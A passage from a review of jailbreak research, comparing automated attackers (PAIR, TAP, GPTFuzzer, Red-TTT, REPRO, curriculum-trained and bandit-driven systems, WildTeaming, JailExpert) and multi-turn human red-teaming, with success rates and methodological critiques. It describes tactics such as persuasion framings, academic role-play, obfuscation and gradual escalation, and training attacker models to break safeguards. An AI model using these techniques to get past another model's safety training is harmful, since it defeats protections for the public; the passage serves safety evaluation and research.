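So a template that got one model to name the banana would stay in the pool and could be tried on a model with a rule against naming cherries. PAIR and TAP, by contrast, start from scratch with each request. Templates that fail at first can also succeed after mutation, much as most of the failed prompts did in Yu and colleagues' test.

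Alotaibi and Ahmed give GPTFuzzer's published success rates as 75% to 88%. *GPTFUZZER* acknowledges that the system depends on people to write the first templates, and that it leaves the malicious query unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it.

### Does the attacker learn from the replies?

PAIR's own results give limited support to the idea that an attacker improves by reading the target's replies. Successes were most likely on the first or second try of a conversation, and a first-try success cannot be due to feedback. In conversations of more than 50 tries, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Removing the instruction to assess each improvement lowered the success rate against Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but the same pair of models had scored 88% in the main test, so the drop is about the size of the variation between runs.

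*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of baseline that Yu and colleagues' test lacked. (Three researchers worked on both studies.) In this resampling baseline, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B acted as the attacker and wrote 120 prompts for each of the 200 HarmBench requests, without seeing the results of any of them. Each figure in the table averages the results of three ways of producing the prompts: asking the attacker directly, using a published rewriting scheme, and using a version of the attacker already trained to jailbreak.

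| Target | One try | PAIR | TAP | Resampling | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Resampling raised the average success rate from about 9% to 55.9%, while PAIR and TAP, with the same budget of 120 prompts, averaged about 14% and 15%. Most of an automated attacker's apparent skill may therefore come from the number of separate attempts it makes. PAIR and TAP may also have done worse because the attacker model had only 7 billion parameters, and a model of that size may be poor at working out from a long record why its prompts failed. The original PAIR tests used the larger Mixtral. The result does not prove that revision never helps, but tests of attackers that revise their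 prompts now need resampling as a baseline.

### Updating the attacker during the attack

PAIR and TAP give the attacker model more text to read but don't change the model itself. Red-TTT (TTT stands for test-time training) changes the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine its output, during the attack. It divides the 120 tries into rounds. In each round, the attacker writes a group of prompts, the target answers them, and a scoring system rewards each prompt. Before the next round, a training step makes the attacker more likely to write the best prompts and less likely to write the others.

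Hu and colleagues use a graded reward because every prompt may fail on a hard request, and a pass-or-fail score would then give the attacker nothing to learn from. The reward combines a classifier's confidence that the request was fulfilled, a score for how specific and convincing the answer is, and a small bonus for any engagement. It is lower for prompts that drift away from the request.

The training step also favours the very best prompts over those that are merely good, because an attack needs only one success. For *n* prompts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the weight given to prompt *i* is

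*A*ᵢ = exp(β*r*ᵢ) / Σ exp(β*r*ⱼ) − 1/*n*,

where the sum runs over all the prompts and β controls how strongly the top rewards dominate. Suppose three prompts earn rewards of 0, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Their weights are about −0.33, −0.21 and 0.55. The second prompt is better than average, and a standard method would make prompts like it more likely, but Red-TTT makes them less likely in order to concentrate on the third. β rises from round to round, so the early rounds spread their encouragement more widely. The best prompts from earlier rounds also stay in the training set.

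Red-TTT raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% and beat resampling in all 12 combinations of target and prompting method. It also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the requests where resampling had failed. In one combination against Llama-3-8B, resampling needed about 17 times as many prompts to match it, though Hu and colleagues do not claim this ratio holds elsewhere.

The improvement depends on getting several settings right together. In that combination, Red-TTT scored 66% and resampling 49%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the weighting formula with the standard one, Red-TTT's rate fell to 50%. Two other ways of dividing the tries gave 46% and 50%, and removing the earlier prompts from the training set gave 46%. All four variants still trained the attacker during the attack, so training alone was not enough to beat resampling by more than a point.

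The attacker may also have learned to get high scores from this particular classifier, which contributed to both the reward and the final verdict. When Hu and colleagues had a separate Gemini model re-score the answers to the directly written prompts, Red-TTT stayed ahead. Their budget counts only the prompts the attacker writes, not the computing needed to train it. The method also requires an attacker whose weights the user can change, so closed models such as ChatGPT can be targets but not attackers.

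### A reported 100% on 36 models

Alotaibi and Ahmed report much higher success rates for their own system, REPRO, which keeps a population of 24 prompts. In each round, it selects the best prompts, and a small open model rewrites them using tactics that have worked before. The same model combines the strengths of two or three prompts into new ones, then critiques the new prompts and discards weak ones before they reach the target. REPRO always carries over the three best prompts from the previous round.

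REPRO succeeded on all 50 requests in a standard set against each of 36 models, from older open ones such as Vicuna-13B to commercial ones such as Grok 4.1 and GPT-5-nano. The researchers had kept query records for 211 requests across five models, and the median for these was 24 queries. That is the size of the starting population, so at least half of the requests needed no evolution. A few needed far more queries, which raised the mean to 161, and the maximum was 5,589.

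The perfect score means that the search's own judge eventually accepted a reply to every request. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the judge guiding the search also supplies the reported success rate, and that the search stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply. Under that rule, even a weak method would approach 100% with enough tries. The 36 results are also not independent, because REPRO carries successful prompts and newly invented tactics from one model to the next, so models tested later faced a better-prepared attacker.

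To check the judge, Alotaibi and Ahmed had two other models re-score 365 replies. Their table of disagreements shows that their judge was the most lenient of the three, although they write that it was the strictest. Of the 237 replies that their judge counted as successes, GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) and a Mistral model rejected 23 (10%). GPT-4 is not always right, but if it had been the judge, a substantial share of the searches would have had to continue past the point where they stopped.

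A smaller test gives a better idea of what REPRO's parts contribute. The researchers cleared everything it had carried over, limited it to 100 rounds, and tried 50 requests on two models. The full system succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-4o-mini and 98% against Llama-3.3-70B. The rates fell to between 88% and 94% without the combining of prompts, the learned choice of tactics or the guaranteed survival of the best prompts. Removing the component that diagnoses why the target refused made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the diagnosis may matter more in longer searches, but this is a second case in which explaining failures to an attacker brought little benefit. They ran each version only once and did not test one with all the components removed, so how much the full system improves on simple resampling is still unknown.

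### Training attackers in advance

An attacking model can also be trained in advance. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write attacks on other models for any goal that a user describes in plain language. A much larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme for the answers. Qwen3-8B received a low reward for output in the wrong format, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for a success. After this training, it succeeded more often than the original version, even on goals it had not been trained on. Qwen3-8B had already been through ordinary safety training, so such training does not necessarily stop someone who can retrain a model from using it to write attacks.

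Training in advance becomes difficult when the target refuses almost everything. If every early prompt earns the same reward of zero, the attacker cannot tell which ones came closest. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, solve this by starting with an easier target. They train a copy of the target to stop refusing, which produces a set of changes to its weights, Δ*W*. They can then apply any fraction α of those changes to the original weights *W*₀:

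*W* = *W*₀ + αΔ*W*.

At α = 1 the target rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original model with its full safeguards. In the banana example, the target at α = 1 would name the fruit for nearly anyone who asked. The attacker starts there and lowers α by 0.2 each time its prompts reach an average score of 60 out of 100, so it attacks six versions of the target, each somewhat harder to jailbreak than the last.

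The steps between versions have to be small enough. When Burzyński and colleagues used only three versions, all three test runs failed on the original model, apparently because the last step was too large. Steps smaller than 0.2 brought no further benefit.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. They first trained a separate attacker for each of four requests that had never succeeded in thousands of earlier tries. The targets were the open models gemma-4-31b-it, with and without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b. The curriculum had a higher average success rate than either alternative in all 12 combinations of request and target. On gpt-oss-120b, its rates ranged from 26% to 61%, while training directly against that model succeeded on only one of the four requests, at a rate of 16%. The curriculum was less reliable on gemma-4-31b-it,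 where its rates ranged from under 1% to 50% and some runs never succeeded.

These figures can't be compared with those for PAIR, Red-TTT or REPRO, because each success here is a single prompt that drew one satisfactory reply. An attacker that succeeds on half of its single tries is far stronger than one that succeeds on half of its requests after 120 tries.

The curriculum lost its lead when the researchers trained one attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 others:

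| Training method | Success on new requests, gemma-4-31b-it | Success on new requests, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The propensity bound, an earlier method, samples replies from a more compliant copy of the target and adjusts the reward for how likely the original target would have been to give them. It had almost completely failed on the single hard requests, often because the attacker kept refusing to write attacks. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that a mixture of easy and hard requests already acts as a curriculum, which would explain why direct training did so well on gpt-oss-120b. An artificial curriculum is most useful when there are no easier requests to learn from.

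The results are somewhat uncertain because different judge models agreed with each other on 78% to 90% of verdicts, and no chemist checked the answers. When gpt-oss-120b was the target, it also judged its own answers, and other judges tended to score those answers lower. The method also requires the target's weights, so outsiders cannot use it directly on closed models, though developers can use it on their own. An attacker costs about $50 if trained on a single request and $200 if trained on several, which developers could afford. Some developers already train attackers in other ways, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

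In separate runs on different requests, the trained attackers converged on prompts that gave the target the role of a scientist, professor or tutor and asked for a thorough answer. In one run that Burzyński and colleagues followed from start to finish, the prompts began as openly adversarial scenarios and were gradually disguised as coursework. Novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment had invented similar innocent reasons for their requests.

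## Human tactics recombined by machine

Attacker models that learn from their own successes tend to settle on one framing, as Burzyński and colleagues' attackers settled on professors and tutors. Some systems counter this by collecting many tactics from people and having a model apply or combine them.

### Forty persuasion techniques

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, began with 40 techniques that people use to persuade one another, drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They say they grouped these into 13 strategies, but their table lists 15. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example of how it could be used to persuade a smoker to quit. The table below gives a selection.

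| Strategy | Techniques it includes |
|---|---|
| Information | Logical appeal, evidence |
| Credibility | Endorsement by an expert or authority, testimony from a non-expert |
| Commitment | Starting with a small request |
| Emotion | Positive or negative emotional appeal, storytelling |
| Scarcity | Time pressure |
| Deception | Misrepresentation, false promises |

Zeng and colleagues then needed a model that could rewrite a forbidden request using any of these techniques. Models with safety training often refused, as ChatGPT had refused some of the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers found one prompt that got GPT-4 to rewrite a single request, and collected three rewritings of it for each technique, 120 in all. They trained GPT-3.5 further on these examples, and the resulting paraphraser also worked on requests about other subjects.

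They tested it on 42 requests, three from each of 14 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. The paraphraser wrote 20 versions of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

None of the plain requests succeeded. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the best techniques, with success rates above 60% in some areas, while threats did poorly. The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, and negative emotional appeals showed the reverse pattern. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. The rates for particular areas are rough because each combination of technique and area covers only three requests, so one easy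 request could produce a rate of 33%.

### Do stronger models resist persuasion better?

For a second test, Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on 230 prompts that had worked, then attacked five models with 50 requests. In each trial, the program tried the 40 techniques until one succeeded or all had failed. For comparison, they ran PAIR with 40 parallel conversations of three rounds each, to match three trials of up to 40 techniques each.

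| Target | Persuasion, 3 trials | Persuasion, 10 trials | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | – | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 4% |

Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about 0.6% would produce a 92% success rate per request.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better, but their evidence is thin. Persuasion worked on more requests with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 in the early trials, but the totals were 44 and 43 after three trials, and 46 and 47 after ten. Persuasion never worked on the Claude models in three trials, so differences between developers' safety training probably mattered more than general ability.

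*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) gives the proposed explanation some support, though it measured how often models changed their stance in a conversation, not whether they answered forbidden requests. On one measure, evidence persuaded GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more often than bare repetition did (40.9% against 32.2%). Smaller open models were persuaded far more often overall, and slightly more often by repetition than by evidence (76.0% against 74.0%). A stronger model may therefore respond more to the quality of an argument and still be harder to persuade.

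Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested newer models that reason before answering. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone but no persuasion. In 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, persuasion raised compliance with requests about making regulated substances from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven persuasion principles raised compliance, from 7 percentage points for flattery and returned favours to 36 for getting the model to agree to a smaller request first.

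The average rise of 16 points is much smaller than the 39 points in the group's earlier study of GPT-4o-mini, but the requests also differed. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss. Their result shows that persuasion can change a borderline decision, but it is weak evidence about requests that a model nearly always refuses.

### Tactics from chat logs

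Social science covers how people persuade other people, but users also try things on chatbots that would make no sense in a human conversation. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that collects such tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The users in these logs had not been recruited to break anything. The researchers processed the logs as follows:

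1. Select single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply.
2. Send each prompt to a model with light safety training, and keep it only if a classifier judges the reply harmful. This removes plain requests that even a weakly protected model refuses.
3. Read about 200 of the remaining prompts and define 35 tactics by hand.
4. Have GPT-4 separate the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it, matching known tactics and defining new ones.
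5. Merge tactics that have similar definitions.

In the last step, a program turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The 16,854 prompts contained 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. These uses merged into 5,688 clusters. Some tactics, such as opening with a content warning or blaming the model in advance for not complying, had little precedent in earlier taxonomies.

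The number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them. Yu and colleagues' coders classified 448 prompts using ten patterns, and a later, coarser analysis of successful attacks built from WildTeaming's tactics found nine families, including fictional framing, role play and obfuscation. The 5,688 clusters are better understood as a detailed list of variations than as thousands of separate weaknesses.

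*WildTeaming at Scale* also presents the logs as a richer source of tactics than existing attack systems, since 400 prompts written by PAIR contained only 162 clusters. But the logs supplied 42 times as many prompts and produced fewer clusters per prompt, about 0.34 compared with about 0.41 for PAIR. New clusters become rarer as a collection grows, so a fair comparison would need samples of equal size.

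To attack a target, WildTeaming draws several tactics at random and has a model, usually Mixtral, rewrite the request using them. In the banana example, one draw might combine humour with a fictional setting, and the next might combine a content warning with an official-sounding role. Two classifiers reject rewritings that drift off topic or become too mild, and the model starts again. Unlike in PAIR, the attacking model never receives the target's replies.

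### Measuring variety as well as success

The ordinary success rate counts every successful attack equally, even if the attacker keeps repeating one trick. Developers want to find many weaknesses, and a single trick may stop working after one round of training. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had this problem. *GPT-Red* (2026), about OpenAI's own attacker model, lists variety among its aims, including different kinds of attack on the same goal.

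*WildTeaming at Scale* measures variety by counting how many different successful attacks a system finds for each request in 30 tries. Two attacks count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The score is

*D* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + *S*₄ + *S*₅) / 5,

where *S*ᵢ is the share of requests with at least *i* different successful attacks. Suppose a system finds five different attacks on one request, two on another and none on a third. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both 2/3, and the other three shares are 1/3, so *D* is about 0.47. The ordinary success rate would be 0.67.

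The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR on 159 requests from HarmBench:

| Target | Success rate, WildTeaming | Success rate, PAIR | *D*, WildTeaming | *D*, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

The two systems were about equally likely to find one successful attack, but WildTeaming found more distinct ones. The contrast was greater with AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 89.3% of requests against Vicuna but had a *D* of only 19.4%. A system that found exactly one attack for every request would have a *D* of 20%.

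PAIR is at a disadvantage on this measure because it revises its own prompts, so its attacks on one request tend to resemble each other. WildTeaming was better at finding several ways to make the same request, but across all requests, the average similarity among successful attacks on Vicuna was almost the same for both systems (0.527 for WildTeaming and 0.530 for PAIR).

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, describes systems that measure variety differently, by filling a grid of harm categories and attack styles and counting the cells in which an attack succeeded. The count is easy to interpret, but someone has to define the styles in advance. *AutoPI* also cites a report that attackers trained to be diverse tend to exploit the diversity measure. For example, an attacker could make its prompts less similar by changing incidental details while using the same trick.

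Adding techniques to a library does not guarantee variety either. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave an AI agent nine attack techniques and let it write more. It added seven, but each new technique made the prompts more novel for only one or two rounds. The average difference between prompts levelled off at about 0.40 however large the library became.

### Learning which combinations to try

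Most random combinations fail against a well-protected model. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) replaced random selection with a program that learns which combinations to try. They used WildTeaming's published data, which includes 50,500 malicious queries and 13,311 tactics. They describe both as crowdsourced, but only the tactics come from users, and GPT-4 wrote the queries.

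An instruction to the attacker model combines one query with one or more tactics. With two tactics in a fixed order, the number of possible instructions is

50,500 × 13,311 × 13,311 ≈ 8.95 trillion.

This count treats the same two tactics in reverse order as a separate instruction and allows a tactic to appear twice. The main experiments used only one tactic at a time, which leaves about 672 million instructions. That is far too many to test, since each run had only 10,000 trials.

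The program is a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler with many machines has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far (exploiting) and others that might pay better (exploring). A contextual bandit also has a description of each option, so it can apply what it learns about one option to similar ones. Each trial works as follows:

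1. Draw 500 combinations of a query and a tactic at random.
2. Convert each combination into 20 numbers, ten from the query's embedding and ten from the tactic's.
3. Have a small neural network estimate each combination's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Draw a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width that reflects the uncertainty, and pick the highest score.
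5. Have the attacker model write a prompt from the chosen combination, send it to the target, and have a judge model label the reply safe or unsafe.
6. Update the network, and block the combination from being used again if it succeeded.

The random draw in step 4 is called Thompson sampling. Suppose combination A has an estimated success chance of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. B will get the higher score about a quarter of the time, so the program sometimes tries B and learns more about it. If later trials leave B's estimate at 0.4 but cut its standard deviation to 0.1, B will get the higher score only about 4% of the time.

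A single setting controls the width of the curves. Zymet and colleagues tested an exploring mode with wide curves, which they call "subtle", and an exploiting mode with narrow curves, which they call "aggressive". The table shows the share of 10,000 trials that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of different queries among the successes.

| Target | Random combination | Exploring mode | Exploiting mode |
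|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the exploiting mode succeeded about five times as often as random combination, but its 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 queries, 22% more than random combination broke. The exploring mode broke 53% more queries than random combination, and its successful prompts were about as varied. A developer looking for as many different failures as possible would do better with the exploring mode, despite its lower success rate. Using three tactics at a time in exploiting mode against Llama-3.3-70B also raised the number of different queries broken, from 1,900 to 2,725, although total successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711.

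Part of the gain may come from easier requests. The bandit chooses the query as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by picking queries that the target rarely refuses. The exploiting mode narrowed its range of queries more than its range of tactics, and concentrated on medical and health topics. Zymet and colleagues also ran both systems without WildTeaming's filter for mild prompts, because it depends on a classifier that WildTeaming's developers trained in-house.

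A separate test on HarmBench removed this problem by fixing the query, so the bandit could choose only the tactic. After 10,000 training trials on WildTeaming's data, the system had up to 150 tries at each of 400 requests. It succeeded on 100% of the requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, a system that invents and stores its own tactics, had scored 97.6% and 67.2%, and PAIR had scored 52.5% and 21.5%.

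Zymet and colleagues copied the rivals' figures from the paper that introduced AutoDAN-Turbo. They followed its limit of 150 tries, but PAIR and the other systems may not have had as many. The copied figures include results for a version of Zeng and colleagues' method limited to five techniques, which scored 27.2% and 16.1%, well below PAIR. Zeng and colleagues had found that their method outscored PAIR when they allowed all 40 techniques and several passes through them.

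The HarmBench comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, random combination, which succeeded in 8.8% of single trials against Llama-3-70B on WildTeaming's queries. At that rate, 150 random tries would almost certainly include a success. Even if some HarmBench requests are harder, the bandit's training may have contributed much less to the 93.4% than the number of tries did.

The bandit's results on a new target are better evidence that it learned something useful. After training against Mistral-7B, the exploiting mode succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training. That is nearly three times the rate for random combination, though well short of the 45.0% the exploiting mode reached when trained on Llama-3-70B. The tests covered only three open models, and the same judge labelled successes during training and produced the reported rates, so the bandit could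 have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

### Reusing earlier attacks

A system can also record which attacks worked and start from those. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, built JailExpert from the successes of four earlier methods, including GPTFuzzer. Each record holds the original request, the finished prompt, the template and type of rewriting that produced it, and counts of later successes and failures.

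JailExpert groups these records by what the attack did to the request. If Φ turns a text into an embedding, *q* is the original request and *J* is the finished prompt, the change is

Δ = Φ(*J*) − Φ(*q*).

Two attacks on unrelated subjects can have a similar Δ if they disguise the request in the same way. For a new request, JailExpert applies the most successful pattern from each group and starts with the results that best match their group's usual change. When one fails, it tries a similar past attack from the same group. It updates the counts after every try, so patterns that stop working lose priority.

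JailExpert had an average success rate of 90% across 110 requests and seven models. (AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 73% in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that every method other than JailExpert averaged below 70%.) JailExpert's reported efficiency on Llama 2 7B works out to between three and four queries per request, compared with about 270 for GPTFuzzer. Removing the stored attacks cut its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo by more than 60%, a larger drop than from removing any other component.

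The records also transferred between models. Using only attacks recorded against GPT-4 Turbo, JailExpert succeeded on 99% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 91% when it used that model's own records. On GPT-3.5, it did somewhat worse with another model's records than with GPT-3.5's own (89% compared with 96%). Wang and colleagues suggest that similar designs or safety training leave models with the same weaknesses. But all seven target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the four source methods had already succeeded against each of them, so the test does not show how long a record stays useful.

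### What a human library provides and what it misses

Human tactics produce readable prompts. WildTeaming's successful attacks on Vicuna had an average perplexity of 8.65, slightly lower than PAIR's 9.42, while attacks made by searching for meaningless strings averaged 4,063. When Wang and colleagues added a perplexity filter to four models, JailExpert's success rate stayed the same on three and fell by less than three percentage points on Llama 3.

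A library also lets a safety team check systematically whether known tactics still work, which an improvising attacker may never do. It may also cover attacks it doesn't list. Dabas et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, report that combinations of a few earlier "skills" can account for attacks outside their collection, and that the explanations improve as the collection grows. But recognising a combination afterwards is easier than finding it beforehand among trillions of candidates.

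Prompts from a large and varied library can also stop working on newer models. When Gautam and colleagues sent newer models unchanged prompts from the dataset built with WildTeaming, the prompts succeeded 44.0% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.8% on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Developers can train on this public dataset, as its creators intended. The underlying tactics may have stayed effective longer than the prompts, but the published tests of WildTeaming and the Capital One system do not include models this recent.

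The larger limitation is that this approach depends on what people have tried and where they tried it. *WildTeaming at Scale* acknowledges that its two logs may not represent all real jailbreak tactics. Like the forum collections, the logs probably miss prompts that people keep private. The researchers also collected only single-message conversations, so their library has few examples of tactics that people build up over several turns.

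## Attacks spread over a conversation, by people and by reasoning models

Most of the attacks described so far fit into one message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over a conversation and reacts to each reply. A common form is gradual escalation, the small-steps tactic that did poorly in Yu and colleagues' brief test on GPT-3.5. In the banana example, a user might ask what fruit to pack for lunch, then which of those fruits needs peeling by hand, and finally for the finished shopping list. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that experts working over several turns could break defences that had looked strong in single-message tests.

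### Expert red teamers against four defences

Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, commissioned experienced red teamers. Most of these had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They typed into a chat window, could not see the model's internals, and could choose among three settings for how much its replies varied. They attacked 240 requests from HarmBench as follows:

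1. A red teamer spends up to 30 minutes on a request, then rates the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. If the attempt was only partly successful, another red teamer starts from scratch without seeing it.
3. A reviewer checks any attempt rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejects it, one more red teamer starts from scratch, and a different reviewer checks the result.
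4. GPT-4o checks the approved attempts and discards any it does not consider successful.

All four defences build on the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content, and it often outputs gibberish as a result. CYGNET, a closed system from Gray Swan AI, uses a similar "circuit breaker". LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal processing during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

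For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open defences. PAIR, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and a method from Perez and colleagues need only the model's replies. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's parameters to search for strings that make it comply. All six put the whole attack in one message.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|
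| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of the automated attacks broke it. People beat this combined figure by about 20 to 65 percentage points on the open defences. The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, which covered only some of these attacks and may have used a different system prompt, so that row is not a direct comparison.

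The CYGNET defence looked stronger than RR in automated tests, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer who relied on the automated results could have chosen the defence that was weaker against skilled people.

Lenient judging is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4o's final check removed 6% to 12% of the human successes that reviewers had approved. But people had other advantages, since up to three of them could each spend half an hour on a request. Li and colleagues say this cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks. The people also attacked through conversations while the machines sent single messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using people from the effect of using conversations.

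Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. On 43 biology questions, people recovered the missing information 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. The red teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of more than five hours per question.

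### Seven tactics and 537 conversations

The red teamers labelled each successful conversation with its main tactic, using a list that Scale AI had developed during commercial projects.

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the forbidden content openly |
| Echoing | Has the model repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention streamline | Asks a series of questions that seem harmless separately but add up to the forbidden request |
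| Injection | Supplies particular wording or instructions to shape the answer |
| Obfuscation | Buries the harmful content among harmless text, symbols or synonyms |
| Output format | Demands a certain style or format |
| Request framing | Adds a context that makes the request seem acceptable, such as fiction or urgency |

("Injection" here is a way of steering the user's own conversation, not prompt injection.)

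Hidden intention streamline, a form of gradual escalation, worked against all four defences, as did obfuscation and direct requests. The success of direct requests is surprising, since GPT-3.5 had refused every plain query in Yu and colleagues' experiment. But a red teamer with half an hour could reword or repeat a request, and one noticed that repetition sometimes worked on DERTA. Each conversation also has only one label, for the main tactic, which leaves out any others the attacker combined with it.

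In an optional survey, red teamers described how they adapted to each defence. After RR produced gibberish or LAT cut an answer short, the conversation seldom recovered, and they had to go back or start again. DERTA was easier to persuade after a refusal. Fiction, usually one of their most reliable tactics, worked less well than they expected on several of the models. Several red teamers complained that the defences blocked harmless subjects, and one said they would not have wanted to use any of these models. Another had used a second language model to write a fake scholarly article that made a false claim look credible to CYGNET, so some of the attacks classed as human had help from AI.

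Li and colleagues released the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each record includes the main tactic, the time taken and the red teamer's notes. The dataset omits the models' replies. It also omits many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security, so it offers less material for training defences on some of the most dangerous subjects. The success rates above imply about 685 successful attacks on HarmBench requests, so the release leaves out at least a fifth of them.

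### Why defences built for single messages failed

Of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.62% took more than one turn. Li and colleagues suggest that the defences failed because their developers had not prepared them for multi-turn conversations. Some developers train models against known single-message attacks, and ordinary refusal training often uses short exchanges. A model can then learn to recognise a forbidden request in an opening message but not one that develops over several messages. DERTA makes it possible for a model to refuse later in an answer, but this does not solve the problem if no single answer clearly calls for refusal.

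*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides better evidence that the conversation itself matters, because it used a program instead of people. The program ran Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation, 20 times for each of ten goals against a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. A judge scored 54.2% of these attacks as successful. In earlier tests, single-message attacks that the defence had not seen before succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The tests used different goals, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

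A conversation also gives the attacker more tries. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in one. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker's gradual steering and use of feedback. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Repetition would achieve less in practice, because some requests are harder than others, but the extra tries could still explain much of the difference. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes the same point about multi-turn methods in general. These methods usually combine prompt writing, control of the conversation and a search budget, so one may beat another only because its budget is larger.

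*MultiBreak* (2026) limits this problem by allowing one attempt of each kind. It found that conversations built from harmless-looking prompts succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same harmful goals. But a different system wrote the single messages, so their quality may also have differed. *M2S* (2025) converts human multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, partly to avoid the cost of having experts conduct each conversation. It reports that this helps bridge the gap in effectiveness between the two formats. This suggests that some of the attacks' effectiveness comes from what people wrote and does not depend on the target's replies.

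### Reasoning models as attackers

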